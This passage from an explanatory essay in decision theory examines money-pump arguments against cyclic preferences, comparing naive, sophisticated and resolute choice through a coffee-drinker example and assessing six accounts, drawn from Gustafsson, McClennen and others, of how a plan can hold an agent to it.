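| Myopic, in McClennen's comparison | Dynamic consistency | Plays, intending to gamble, but takes the certain sum | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Agreement | Takes the ticket, because she foresees that she wouldn't gamble | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Separability | Plays, and gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

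The gambler in the first row begins with a plan for the whole tree and then abandons it, so in the terms used for the money pumps she is naive rather than myopic. Writers also disagree about what "dynamic consistency" means. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses it to mean that someone does in a tree what she would do if she could settle everything at the start. By that definition, the sophisticated gambler violates dynamic consistency, because she doesn't choose the plan she would most like to carry out. McClennen would say that she satisfies dynamic consistency but violates agreement.

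The naive coffee drinker who aims for B in the Standard Money Pump violates dynamic consistency when she reaches node 3 and pays for A−. The sophisticated drinker violates agreement in the Upfront Money Pump, where she ends with A− although she would hardly pick it from a list that also contained A. A resolute drinker who plans to keep A in that pump violates separability when she turns down C at the last node, because she would swap A for C if someone offered her the trade on its own.

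The gambler, however, has a favourite among her three prospects, so she knows which plan to adopt. The drinker has no favourite.

### Picking from a cycle

Davidson and colleagues relied on the rule that one should choose an option to which one prefers no other. Gustafsson calls this the Maximization Rule. The table shows the drinker's preferences among the pump's four outcomes.

| Cup | She prefers it to | She prefers these to it |
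|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C |
| A− | B | A, C |
| B | C | A, A− |
| C | A, A− | B |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so the Maximization Rule permits none of the options, just as it permitted none of Mr. S.'s three posts. The drinker therefore needs a more permissive rule.

One candidate is the rule that the naive drinker used to exclude A−, which Gustafsson takes from Schwartz (1990) and calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule. An option Y covers X if she prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything she prefers X to. The rule permits her to choose X if and only if no available option covers it.

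- **A:** she prefers only C to it. She prefers A to B, but doesn't prefer C to B, so C doesn't cover A. The rule permits A.
- **B:** she prefers A and A− to it. She prefers B to C, but prefers neither A nor A− to C, so neither covers B. The rule permits B.
- **C:** she prefers only B to it. She prefers C to A, but doesn't prefer B to A, so B doesn't cover C. The rule permits C.
- **A−:** she prefers A to it, and the only cup to which she prefers A− is B. She prefers A to B as well, so A covers A−. The rule excludes A−.

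If someone objects to her choosing A because she prefers C, she can reply that she prefers A to B, and B to C. She can give a similar reply if she chooses B or C. She has no such reply if she chooses A−, because the objection is that she prefers A, and she prefers A− only to B, which she doesn't prefer to A.

This result depends on her preferring C to A−. If she preferred A− to C, A would no longer cover A−, because she doesn't prefer A to C, and the rule would permit her to plan to pay for the cup she already has. The coffee drinker does prefer C to A−, so she escapes the Standard pump if she is resolute, but the sophisticated drinker escaped it whichever of the two she preferred.

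It also requires the right choice rule. Schwartz had proposed a different one in 1970, the Generalized Optimal-Choice Rule. Under this rule, she may choose any member of a group of options if she prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it and no smaller group within it has the same property. Suppose such a group contains A. She prefers C to A, so it must also contain C. She prefers B to C and A− to B, so it must contain B and A− as well. Starting from any other cup leads to the same four, because she prefers A to A−. The only such group is therefore the whole set, and the rule permits all four cups.

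A resolute drinker who followed this rule could plan from the outset to pay a cent for A, and then carry out her plan. Resoluteness therefore stops the pump only if something else removes A− from the list. Rabinowicz removes it by assuming that she would never choose A− while A is available, because other things being equal she would rather not spend money. This assumption is hard to dispute, and it doesn't rely on a general rule. The naive drinker can accept it too, but she applies it afresh at each node, whereas the resolute drinker applies it once, at the start.

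Every rule that permits a choice from a cycle also violates a requirement that decision theorists call α: an option worth choosing from a large set is still worth choosing from any smaller set that contains it. Whichever cup the drinker picks from A, B and C, she prefers one of the others, and she would reject her pick if those two were the only options. Rabinowicz, citing Verbeek, notes that a trader can exploit this violation. Suppose she has A and pays two cents to swap it for C when those are the only options. The trader then lets her choose among A, B and C, and offers her a cent if she takes A. If her rule permits A and the cent is enough to make her choose it, she ends up with A again and has lost a cent. A resolute drinker who knew about both stages could make a plan that avoids this loss, but a drinker who applied her rule separately at each stage could not rely on it to protect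 her.

### Benign and vicious cycles

Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one of its options is choiceworthy (worth choosing) when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. On his account, a cycle can be benign because a preference between two options does not determine what is worth choosing when a third is available.

The reasons behind a cycle can help settle which options are choiceworthy. The tenant's three flats each come first on one criterion, second on another and third on the remaining one, so nothing distinguishes them. Rabinowicz reports a common view that all the options in such cases are equally choiceworthy, and he suggests that Schumm's boxes of ornaments can be treated similarly. For the lawn, he suggests that only one option is choiceworthy, which is to keep crossing until one more crossing would mean that the total time saved no longer makes up for the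 total damage, compared with an untouched lawn.

The coffee drinker could reason in the same way. C tastes best to her, just as the untouched lawn looks best. Starting from C, she can cut down on sugar as long as the coffee tastes no worse than C. She can go as far as B, which tastes the same to her as C, but not to A, which tastes noticeably worse. She therefore has a reason to pick B from the full set, even though she would pick A over B if those were the only two options. This reason comes from what she cares about in coffee. The tenant has preferences with the same structure but no corresponding reason to pick one of the flats.

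The distinction matters to the resolute drinker but not to the myopic or sophisticated one, because only she must find an acceptable outcome before adopting a plan. If her cycle is vicious, no plan is justified, and Rabinowicz says she faces a genuine quandary.

McClennen avoids the problem by stipulation. He holds that "a method of evaluation must leave the agent with something to choose", whatever the set of options. As Rabinowicz reads him, this makes every cycle benign. In Lotito's version, any finite set of plans must contain at least one that the agent doesn't rank below the others. If ranking means comparing plans in pairs, the drinker fails this requirement, since she ranks every cup below some other. To meet it, she must evaluate the whole set in a way that doesn't simply repeat her pairwise preferences.

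Critics of cyclic preferences can also use McClennen's stipulation. It is a condition on rational methods of evaluation, so anyone whose method leaves her with nothing to choose counts as irrational. To show that her cycle is benign, a person has to produce a rule or reason that picks out an acceptable option, as the coffee drinker can, because the stipulation can't show this for her.

Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, agrees that a person with cyclic preferences would be safe if she were capable of resolute choice, and considers lacking this capacity a misfortune rather than a fault. But Rabinowicz reports Sobel's worry that even a resolute person with a benign cycle might be unable to settle on a plan. For Sobel, how welcome an outcome is depends on what one believes. To prefer one outcome to another is to prefer it on the assumption that one of the two will happen. A cycle can arise because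 this assumption is different for each pair. If the person assumes only that one of the three outcomes will happen, she can rank all three without a cycle and identify the best.

As the coffee drinker makes up her mind to choose an outcome, she becomes more certain that she will get it, and this change in her beliefs may make her prefer another outcome. If she turns to that one, the same thing may happen again, and it might happen with every option. This is a serious problem for people whose preferences depend on what they expect to happen, but she doesn't seem to be one of them, because becoming certain that she will have two lumps of sugar doesn't change how they taste or how much sugar they contain.

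### Three plans for the Upfront Money Pump

Suppose the drinker uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which allows her to plan to end with A, B or C. We can see where each plan goes against her preferences in the Upfront Money Pump by comparing, at each node, the cup she gets by following the plan with the cup she would get if she abandoned it at that node and chose by backward induction from then on.

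| Plan ends in | Node 1: A− or go on | Node 2: B or go on | Node 3: C or A | Goes against her preference at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes on, since A ≻ A− | Goes on, since A ≻ B | Keeps A, although C ≻ A | Node 3 |
| B | Goes on, although A− ≻ B | Takes B, since B ≻ C | Not reached | Node 1 |
| C | Goes on, since C ≻ A− | Goes on, although B ≻ C | Takes C, since C ≻ A | Node 2 |

Each of the three plans requires her to act against a preference exactly once. The remaining plan, which her choice rule excludes, is to pay the cent at node 1. It never requires her to act against a preference, so she can follow it without resolve. If she refused to pay, she would take B at node 2, and she prefers A− to B.

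Each plan requires her to act against her preferences at a different time. If she plans to keep A, her preferences agree with the plan until the last offer, when she has to turn down a cup she would rather have. If she plans to take B, she has to refuse A− as soon as she adopts the plan, but after that she would take B even without a plan. If she plans to take C, she has to let B go at node 2, and then her preferences favour the plan again. Which plan is hardest to follow can therefore depend on whether a person struggles more to begin or to hold out at the end.

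The plans also differ in how the final cup compares with her original A. She prefers C to A, and a plan that ends with A leaves her where she began, but she likes B less than A, which she could have kept for free. If she stops at B, she hasn't paid anything, so the trader has not pumped her, but she has followed a plan that her rule permits and ended up with a cup she would have refused in a straight swap. A sophisticated drinker in the Standard pump never ends with a cup that she likes less than her first one, but a resolute drinker can if she plans to stop at B.

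Choosing a cup may not determine which plan to adopt. In the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, one path leads to A, one to A−, three to B and three to C. Rabinowicz imagines someone who plans to reach B by accepting the first two offers and refusing the third. After the first swap, she could delay the second until the last stage, when the trader would repeat the offer, and still end with B. If she cares only about the cup, she has no reason to prefer the original path. To rule out the delay, she must also judge some ways of getting the cup more choiceworthy than others.

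McClennen has a further standard, but it doesn't help the drinker choose because no plan meets it. He treats a person over time as a series of selves who have to coordinate. According to Lotito, he counts a plan for coordinating them as optimal only if there is no alternative that every self would prefer. The standard suits people whose selves want different things, but the drinker's selves all have the same cyclic preferences, so for every cup there is another that all of them prefer.

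Lotito also reports a weaker condition, which McClennen uses to say when people can be expected to be resolute. Each self must do better under the plan than it would without resolve. In the Upfront pump, the drinker would end with A− if she were sophisticated. All her selves prefer A and C to A−, but they prefer A− to B, so the plans that end with A and C meet the condition and the plan that ends with B does not. In the Standard pump, sophistication would leave her with C, and the only cup that her selves prefer to C is B, so only the plan that ends with B meets the condition. Her preferences are the same in both pumps, so the difference comes from the order of the trader's offers.

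The cycle alone cannot single out one cup. If we rename the cups, calling A "B", B "C" and C "A", her preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A become B ≻ C, C ≻ A and A ≻ B, which is the same list. Any rule based only on her preferences among these three cups must therefore permit all of them or none. Adding A− to the options breaks the symmetry but doesn't help her choose. For example, a rule that ranked each cup by how many others she prefers it to would rank A and C above B, but only because the trader chose to charge for A. If he had charged for B instead, the same rule would rank A and B above C.

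The drinker therefore has to choose her plan on other grounds, such as her reason for stopping at B, or pick one arbitrarily. Gustafsson illustrates resolute choice with someone who refuses every offer in the Upfront pump and keeps A, while Rabinowicz's example is someone who ends with B. Both people could have the same preferences.

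## What holds the chooser to the plan, and do the preferences survive?

Suppose the drinker plans to keep A in the Upfront Money Pump. She refuses to pay the cent at node 1 and turns down B at node 2. At node 3 the trader makes his last offer, C for A. She prefers C and is free to take it. If she keeps A anyway, something about having adopted the plan must explain why.

In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book, McClennen himself stated the objection that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out. On this view, a person at a later node always chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem, so she will drop a resolute plan when it requires her to pass up something she prefers. Resolute plans would then be no real alternative to sophisticated choice, and it would be no criticism of sophisticated people that they do worse than someone who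 could carry out such a plan.

In the Upfront pump, expecting to break her resolution would hurt the drinker. If she expects at node 2 that she would take C at node 3, she will take B instead, and if she foresees this at node 1, she will pay the cent. Actually breaking the resolution wouldn't hurt her, because if she took C at node 3, she would have paid nothing and would have a cup she prefers to A. A mistaken belief that she would keep A would also keep her from paying, but only by luck, so she needs good grounds at node 1 for believing that she would turn down C at node 3.

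Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how a plan could give the drinker such grounds, and rejects all six as answers to the money-pump argument. The accounts differ on what changes in her when she adopts the plan and whether she still prefers C to A at node 3.

### Acting against the preference

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, which Gustafsson attributes to the philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak, adopting a plan changes none of the drinker's preferences. At node 3 she prefers C to A but keeps A anyway. This stops the money pump and leaves the whole cycle in place, which is all a defender of cyclic preferences would want.

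Gustafsson objects that the chooser's preference already reflects everything she cares about. If anything favoured A strongly enough at node 3, she wouldn't prefer C, so keeping A seems irrational. Gauthier replies that following the plan gets her A, whereas without a plan she would have ended up with A−. Michael Bratman answers that by node 3 the alternative to A is C, which she prefers, rather than A−. Their exchange is part of a wider dispute about whether one can rationally act against a present preference. The other accounts try to explain how the drinker can stick to her plan without doing so.

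### Revising the preference

Perhaps adopting the plan changes what the chooser prefers. Rabinowicz reads McClennen's 1990 book this way, using the example of someone who plans to stop at B in the Money Pump with Repeated Offers. At the start she prefers A− to B. By the time she has made the two swaps, her commitment to the plan has led her to prefer B to A−, so she has no trouble refusing the last offer. Lotito instead reads McClennen as saying that a resolute person carries out her plan even when it requires a choice she disprefers at the time, without revising her preferences.

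If the coffee drinker revises her preferences to fit the plan of keeping A, she comes to prefer A to each of A−, B and C. Nothing the trader offers then tempts her, so the money pump stops, but she no longer prefers C to A.

However, reversing one preference may not remove the cycle. If she still prefers C to A−, she now places C between A and A−, which differ by only a cent. She also still has the cycle A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A−. She could remove it by ranking A− above C as well, which would give her the order A, A−, B, C. Someone would rank the cups this way if she cared about her sugar intake and her money but had stopped caring about taste.

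Gustafsson distinguishes a money pump from a money-pump argument, which uses the pump as evidence that the victim's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the drinker has to give up C ≻ A to escape, the trader's scheme fails, but the argument against her original preferences succeeds.

Several philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Sven Ove Hansson, have objected that a rational person must be free to revise her preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising them isn't irrational, but argues that escaping a money pump by changing one's preferences doesn't vindicate the original ones.

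A defender could add that the revision need only be temporary. The drinker might prefer A to C until the trader has made his last offer, and then go back to preferring C. Her cyclic preferences would survive in the sense that she has them before and after meeting the trader. But she would have to suspend them whenever acting on them would cost her money, which is close to admitting that they are a bad guide to choice.

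Gustafsson also objects that if adopting a plan changes the drinker's preferences, she has two ways to refuse the first offer. She can adopt the plan and change her preferences, or refuse without adopting it and keep them. The decision tree should show both options, but the Upfront pump has only one branch for refusing. The same objection applies to people who escape the pump by binding themselves.

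### Binding oneself, and what it costs

On the Constraint Approach, which Gustafsson traces to Strotz and Hammond, a person who has adopted a plan can no longer leave it. At node 3, the drinker still prefers C to A, but she can't choose C. She therefore avoids the money pump while keeping her cyclic preferences.

This is hard to believe as a description of ordinary planning. Someone who has decided to skip dessert can still order it, and people who keep to their plans generally feel they could have done otherwise. Gustafsson cites a 1998 article by McClennen and Shapiro for the complaint that the approach needs an implausible account of ability.

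People can bind themselves by other means, as Odysseus did when he sailed past the Sirens tied to the mast. But the ropes were one of his options, and a tree that includes such an option is a different decision problem from one that doesn't. The Upfront pump doesn't include one, so a drinker who escapes by binding herself has escaped from a different tree, and the original pump still works against her.

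Suppose we add the missing option, so that the drinker can bind herself at node 1 to refuse every offer. Gustafsson points out that this option may have a price. If she goes on without binding herself, backward induction leads her to B, as before, so whether she binds herself depends on the price.

| Price of binding | Her preferences among the results | What she does | What she ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
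| Nothing | A ≻ A− ≻ B | Binds herself | A |
| Half a cent | A less half a cent ≻ A− ≻ B | Binds herself | A less half a cent |
| Two cents | A− ≻ A less two cents ≻ B | Pays the trader his cent | A− |

Gustafsson needs only the last row, where the price is high enough to put the chooser back in the original money pump. The middle row isn't much better for her, since she still pays to keep a cup she could have kept by saying no three times.

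The trader would find it harder to deter her from buying a device that bound her to take C. If the fee were small, she would prefer C less the fee to A−, A− to B, and B to C less the fee. Her preferences among the three options at node 1 would form a cycle, so backward induction wouldn't settle her choice without a rule for choosing among all three. The trader would have to raise the fee until the better taste of C was no longer worth the money to her. She would then prefer A− to both alternatives and pay the cent.

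Binding oneself often costs little or nothing, but this doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument, because for him one possible case of expensive binding is enough.

McClennen also thought that the price of binding mattered, but he used it to argue for resolute choice. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* he describes an entrepreneur who sees that a sophisticated person will pay a modest fee for his services. Whatever happens, she would do better to act as her own agent and avoid the fee, as a resolute person can.

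Adrian Piper illustrates McClennen's view with numbers in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. Irene wants to diet later but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Now, she rates sticking to the diet at 5, having the jaw wired at 4 and abandoning the diet at 1. Later, she will rate sticking to it at 3, the wired jaw at 1 and abandoning it at 5. Both now and later, she would rather stick to the diet unaided than have her jaw wired. Piper suggests that if Irene later remembers she was prepared to have her jaw wired, relief at having avoided it may keep her on the diet.

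We can see from the numbers why Irene would like to be resolute, but not how she manages it. If the dentist hasn't wired her jaw, she can abandon the diet, and at that point she rates abandoning it highest. The coffee drinker is in the same position at node 3. She would rather keep A by her own resolve than pay for a device, but that preference gives her no reason to turn down C when there is no device.

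Rabinowicz rejects the charge that resolute people merely add an option to the tree. He says the charge would be fair only if choosing a plan and following it were a single decision. As a resolute person carries out her plan, she meets new opportunities to leave it and has to decide at each node, so her plan is a path through the original tree.

This is a good defence of someone who acts against her preferences at node 3. It doesn't help someone who can no longer take C, because her first decision did settle everything. For someone who revises her preferences, the defence is only partial. She still has choices to make at nodes 2 and 3, but she makes them with preferences she wouldn't have had if she had refused the first offer without adopting the plan. It is harder to imagine a trader charging for a change of mind than for a rope, but Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a charge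 be possible.

### Wanting to be steadfast

By 1997 McClennen no longer claimed that adopting a plan always changes one's preferences. As Rabinowicz reports, he now thought that in some cases adopting a plan might make any other action unfeasible. In others, the person's ordinary preferences might stay the same, but she would follow the plan because of a second-order preference for steadfastness. He expected the right account to combine all three ideas, but admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory." Gustafsson cites a 2009 work by McClennen for the idea that the description of an outcome should include how the person reached it. At one time or another, then, McClennen drew on four of the six accounts.

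Combining the two explanations doesn't remove the objections to either. If the drinker turns down C because she no longer prefers it, she has conceded the argument against her old preferences. If she turns it down because she can't take it, someone could have charged her for that restriction.

The Second-Order Approach seems more promising. At node 3 the drinker prefers C to A as a cup of coffee, but she also has a second-order preference to act on her plan rather than on her taste for C. If the second-order preference is stronger, she keeps A and her preference C ≻ A survives.

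Following Steele, Gustafsson objects that if steadfastness matters enough to motivate the chooser, it is one of the things she cares about. It therefore belongs in her overall preference between keeping A as planned and taking C against the plan. Expected utility theory applies to these overall preferences. Once we include steadfastness, she prefers to keep A, and calling part of her motive "second-order" adds nothing.

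McClennen didn't want resolute choice to depend on a taste for consistency. Piper notes in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen set aside cases where someone values acting in line with her earlier choices or likes living by rules. Piper agrees with him, because whether someone has such a taste is an accident of character, and someone who has it needs no special motive to stick to her plans.

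Piper offers a different reason for keeping a resolution, that doing so preserves a unified and coherent self. Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to hospital. When the time comes, she has learned nothing new but is inclined to pay a limousine service instead, which would cost her less overall. For Piper, the coherence of Phoebe's experience over time is a good that justifies driving him anyway. But this reason doesn't help someone who wants to keep cyclic preferences, because Piper counts transitive preferences as part of the coherence that resolute people preserve.

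A better reply to the objection about overall preferences comes from work on temptation. In *Resolutions provide reasons*, Bales and Handfield (2021) argue that a resolution gives a person a second-order reason, a reason about how to treat her other reasons. The usual objection to treating resolutions as reasons is that anyone could then create a reason to do something merely by resolving to do it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Bales and Handfield argue that second-order reasons avoid it. On this view, the drinker's resolution would give her a reason not to act on the attractions of C without adding to the attractions of A, so we couldn't simply count it in A's favor.

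Richard Holton gives a related account in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. For him, a resolution is a pair of intentions, one to do something and another to protect the first from temptation. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first, so the pair is no safer than a single intention.

This worry is less serious for the coffee drinker, whose taste for C is no stronger at node 3 than it was when she made her plan. But for the same reason, she lacks the usual justification for a resolution. A smoker who resolves to quit is defending a considered judgement against a passing one, whereas the coffee drinker has never judged A to be better than C.

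### Describing the outcomes more finely

If steadfastness belongs in the drinker's overall preferences, we can include it explicitly. On the Fine-Grained Approach, which Gustafsson finds in Machina (1989) and McClennen (2009), an outcome includes how the person arrived at it. At node 3, she therefore chooses between A with the plan kept and C with the plan broken, rather than between A and C. She prefers the first, and can still prefer C to A when no plan is involved.

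When outcomes are described this way, she clearly prefers keeping A as planned to every other outcome. She may still have cyclic preferences among the outcomes that break the plan, preferring A− to B, B to C and C to A−. But she never acts against a preference by following the plan, so she needs nothing to bind her to it. It may even be impossible to present her with the original money pump, because an outcome that records what the rest of the tree was like can't appear in a different kind of tree.

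But we could use the same method to excuse almost anything. A person could claim to prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A" while preferring A− to B in all other circumstances. If every difference of this sort counts, we can redescribe the outcomes to remove any apparent cycle, and no sequence of choices would be evidence of irrational preferences.

Gustafsson therefore proposes a limit, which is that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. John Broome had proposed that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The two principles disagree about outcomes so unlike each other that rationality requires a person neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent between them. Broome's principle would treat such outcomes as the same, which Gustafsson finds implausible, while Gustafsson's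 distinguishes them.

The coffee case seems to be a problem for this limit. Someone who cares only about taste and can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar should arguably be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C. A would then be the same outcome as B, and B the same as C. But she may prefer C to A, which would make those two different outcomes. Gustafsson replies that she can tell A from B indirectly, because A tastes noticeably different from C and B does not. She can tell B from C in the same way.

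With the limit in place, Gustafsson thinks the drinker cannot rationally care at node 3 about having kept to her plan. She adopted the plan to avoid paying for A, and by node 3 nobody can make her pay for it any more. Her earlier decision to keep A is not in itself a reason to keep it. Nor can she appeal to her earlier wishes, because she already preferred C to A when she adopted the plan.

She might care instead about not falling victim to a money pump. In the Standard pump, this would lead her to keep B at node 3, because taking A− would mean paying for a cup that she could have had for free. Gustafsson answers that she lost the chance to keep A for free when she made the first swap. It is now a sunk cost, one that no later choice can recover, and it should make no difference to whether she would rather have A− or B. (Nozick had argued in 1993 that people need not always ignore sunk costs,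 but Gustafsson sides with a published rebuttal.)

The Upfront pump looks like a better case for her, because there she has to refuse only the first offer, before she has lost anything. Gustafsson's reply goes back through the tree:

1. Once she has refused A−, the trader can no longer pump her, so a wish not to fall victim to a pump has no effect at nodes 2 and 3.
2. She would therefore take C at node 3, and because she foresees this, she would take B at node 2.
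3. At node 1 her real choice is between A− and B. If she hates being pumped enough, she refuses A− and ends with B.
4. But she knows at node 1 that she won't end up with A whatever she does there. She should treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk, and choose A− over B as she normally would.

The fourth step is open to doubt. At node 1 the drinker still has A and could keep it by refusing three offers. Only her prediction that she would take C stops her, and a defender of resolute choice might say that the loss isn't sunk, because she could still prevent it. The first three steps are harder to dispute, and they show that disliking being pumped would save her the cent but wouldn't let her keep A.

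Machina's example seems to show that a rational person may look back at what might have happened. In Gustafsson's retelling, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail should get the treat, and the mother now prefers giving it to her.

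Her preferences seem reasonable, but they don't fit expected utility theory as it stands. If a treat for either child is worth u, the toss is worth ½u + ½u = u, no more than giving one of them the treat directly. And if she considered only what can still happen after the toss, she would again have one treat and two children, and would want to toss again. She seems to prefer giving Abigail the treat because of a now-closed branch of the tree where the coin landed tails and Benjamin got it. If she may take that branch into account, perhaps the drinker may take her own plan into account.

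Gustafsson replies that the mother wanted to toss a coin because she cares about fairness. It is rational to prefer a fair distribution to an unfair one, so under his principle Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Suppose a fair result is worth f and an unfair one is worth u, which is less than f. The toss is then worth ½f + ½f = f, which is more than u. After heads, the mother can give the treat to Abigail fairly or to Benjamin unfairly, and she prefers the fair result. She can still bring about either outcome, so she can compare them without considering the rest of the tree. James Joyce gave much the same answer in 1999.

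Whether the drinker can make a similar move depends on whether keeping to a plan is something to care about in the way fairness is. Benjamin could complain if his mother ignored a toss that had gone his way, but nobody, not even the drinker's earlier self, could complain if the drinker took C. Someone who takes pride in finishing what she starts may not be convinced. Gustafsson admits that he is restricting what people can rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. He cites Broome's argument that without some such restriction, the requirements of rationality would have no force.

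### When nothing favours leaving the plan

The Conservative Approach, which Gustafsson takes from a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz, is much less demanding. A person follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to leave it. The drinker's preferences don't change, and she prefers to leave the plan at node 3, so she takes C. She foresees this and pays the cent at node 1, so the approach doesn't protect her.

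The Conservative Approach protects people who can't rank their options. Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still has none if the music job pays slightly less. She has a post in law, turns down one in music and plans to stay where she is. Someone then offers her the same music post at the lower salary. Without a plan she might accept, and have a worse version of a job she had just refused. On the Conservative Approach she stays in law, because she doesn't prefer the new offer to her current job.

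Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires her to stay. When she made her plan, her only objection to the badly paid music post was presumably that she could have had the better-paid one. She no longer can, so that objection no longer applies, and taking the post is no more irrational than keeping her current one. He also says it is unclear whether Rabinowicz meant the approach as a requirement. Rabinowicz stressed that a person may rationally expect to follow her plan in such cases, which is a claim about what she will do. If the approach is read as that claim, it is consistent with separability.

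The Conservative Approach is also relevant to the drinker who plans to stop at B in the Money Pump with Repeated Offers. She could get the same cup by delaying her second swap, and the delay would spare her the offer of A−, which she would otherwise have to refuse. Her plan must therefore specify when she trades, and something has to hold her to the timing too. If she is indifferent about the delay, on the Conservative Approach she trades on schedule, but she would still need another motive to refuse A− at the end.

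Revising her preference between B and A− wouldn't determine the timing. To settle the timing, the preference change that Rabinowicz finds in McClennen's 1990 book must also apply to outcomes that include how she got her coffee. But then one could object that the drinker cares about her plan for its own sake. She could avoid this objection by planning only to end with B, but she would then have adopted a goal without settling how to reach it.

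The table applies each account to the drinker who planned to keep A in the Upfront pump.

| Account | What changes in her | Does C ≻ A survive? | Does it stop the pump? | Main objection | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Nothing in her preferences; she acts against them | Yes | Yes | Her preference for C already reflects everything she cares about | Following the plan gets her A, and without it she would have had A− |
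| Revision | She comes to prefer A to C | No | Yes | Escaping by changing her preferences concedes that the old ones were at fault | Rational people may revise their preferences, perhaps only for a time |
| Constraint | She can no longer take C | Yes | Yes, if binding is available and cheap enough | Binding is an extra option, and someone can put a price on it | Binding often costs little or nothing |
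| Second-Order | She gains a preference for steadfastness | Yes, as a preference between cups | Yes | Steadfastness belongs in her overall preferences | A resolution may give her a reason not to act on some of her other reasons |
| Fine-Grained | She cares whether she kept to the plan | Yes, where no plan is involved | Yes | The bare fact of a past decision gives her no reason to care | It can be rational to care how an outcome came about, as the mother does |
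| Conservative | She follows the plan unless she prefers to leave it | Yes | No | She would leave the plan for C | It was meant for people who have no preference for leaving |

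## Is it rational to follow a plan one now prefers to abandon?

Suppose the drinker can keep A at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, although she still prefers C. Defenders of resolute choice think she can rationally do so, because people who keep to such plans do better than people who decide afresh at every node. Their opponents reply that this advantage gives her a reason to make the plan at node 1, but no reason to keep A at node 3.

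### The pragmatic case for resoluteness

McClennen judges principles of choice by their results. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) quotes his 1990 book, where he counts a principle as valid if ignoring it would lead people to choose means "insufficient to desired ends". Sophisticated choice seems to fail this test. The sophisticated drinker pays a cent for A, while a resolute drinker with the same preferences and offers keeps A for free. Andreou similarly suggests, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, that paying to precommit may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control.

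Gauthier's version of the argument, which Thoma sets out in detail, starts from an example of Hume's. Two farmers have fields that ripen at different times. Each would most like to be helped without helping in return, followed by both helping, both harvesting alone, and helping without being helped. Once the early farmer's crop is in, he has nothing to gain by helping. The late farmer foresees this and refuses to help him, so both harvest alone, although both would have preferred to help each other. They could do better if the early farmer could sincerely promise to help in return, but he can do so only if he expects to have a reason to keep his promise once his own crop is in.

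Gauthier concludes that we should judge whole ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and then judge each act by whether the best way of deliberating recommends it. Under the test he proposes, someone who has made a resolution may drop it only if carrying it out now would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

At node 3, the drinker would pass this test by keeping A, because she prefers A to the A− she would have paid for without a plan. But the result depends on how she would have chosen without a plan. Had she chosen myopically, she would have ended with C, which she prefers to A, so the test would let her abandon her plan.

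### What counts as doing better

The early farmer ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, so we can say which way of deliberating serves him best, but the drinker has no such ranking. The table lists four ways of choosing in the Upfront pump, and she prefers the result in each row to the result in the next.

| Way of choosing | Final cup |
|---|---|
| Resolute, with a plan to keep A | A |
| Sophisticated | A− |
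| Resolute, with a plan to take B | B |
| Myopic | C |

She also prefers the result in the last row to the one in the first, because C ≻ A. Ranking the ways of choosing by her preferences over their results therefore gives the same cycle as those preferences. Resoluteness ranks above sophistication if she plans to keep A but below it if she plans to take B, and myopia ranks above the plan to keep A.

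The pragmatic argument therefore needs some reason to treat A− as a worse result than the others. The obvious reason seems to be that A− is the same coffee as A but leaves the agent with a cent less. Thoma argues that most decision theorists cannot use this reason, because they hold that acting rationally means doing well according to one's preferences among complete outcomes. On that view, the preference for A over A− is one preference among several, and going against it is no worse than going against the preference for C over A.

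She goes further and claims that no choice rule based only on preferences between outcomes could permit B and exclude A− (in the notation used here). She reasons that the two are in the same position, since the drinker prefers each to one other cup and prefers two others to it. Her claim about choice rules is too strong. The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits B and excludes A−, because it depends on which cups those are as well as how many there are. Still, the rule excludes A− because of a pattern in the drinker's rankings, and would do so even if no money were involved. It doesn't explain why wasting a cent matters more than ending with a cup the drinker likes less than another.

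If we grant that paying for A is a mistake, the pragmatic argument supports the fairly modest conclusion that the drinker should have some plan that avoids A− and be able to keep to it. It doesn't favour keeping A over the plans for B and C.

### Reasons at node 1 and reasons at node 3

Bratman objects to Gauthier that by node 3 the alternative to A is C rather than A−. This objection does not challenge the drinker's case for making the plan. Gustafsson says the rationale for the plan may be compelling when she adopts it, but it no longer applies once the plan has stopped achieving her ends.

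The objection relies on separability, the principle that what is rational for an agent at a node depends only on what she can still reach from it. At node 3, the drinker can reach only A and C. The same is true of a café customer with the same preferences who has just been handed A and can swap it for C. Separability therefore implies that if it is irrational for the customer to refuse C, it is irrational for the drinker too.

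Separability still allows the past to matter when it changes what the remaining outcomes are like. If the drinker had promised a friend to keep A, taking C would mean breaking a promise, which it would not for the café customer. Separability also concerns what is rational rather than what people will actually do, so a person can accept it and still correctly predict that she will stick to her plan.

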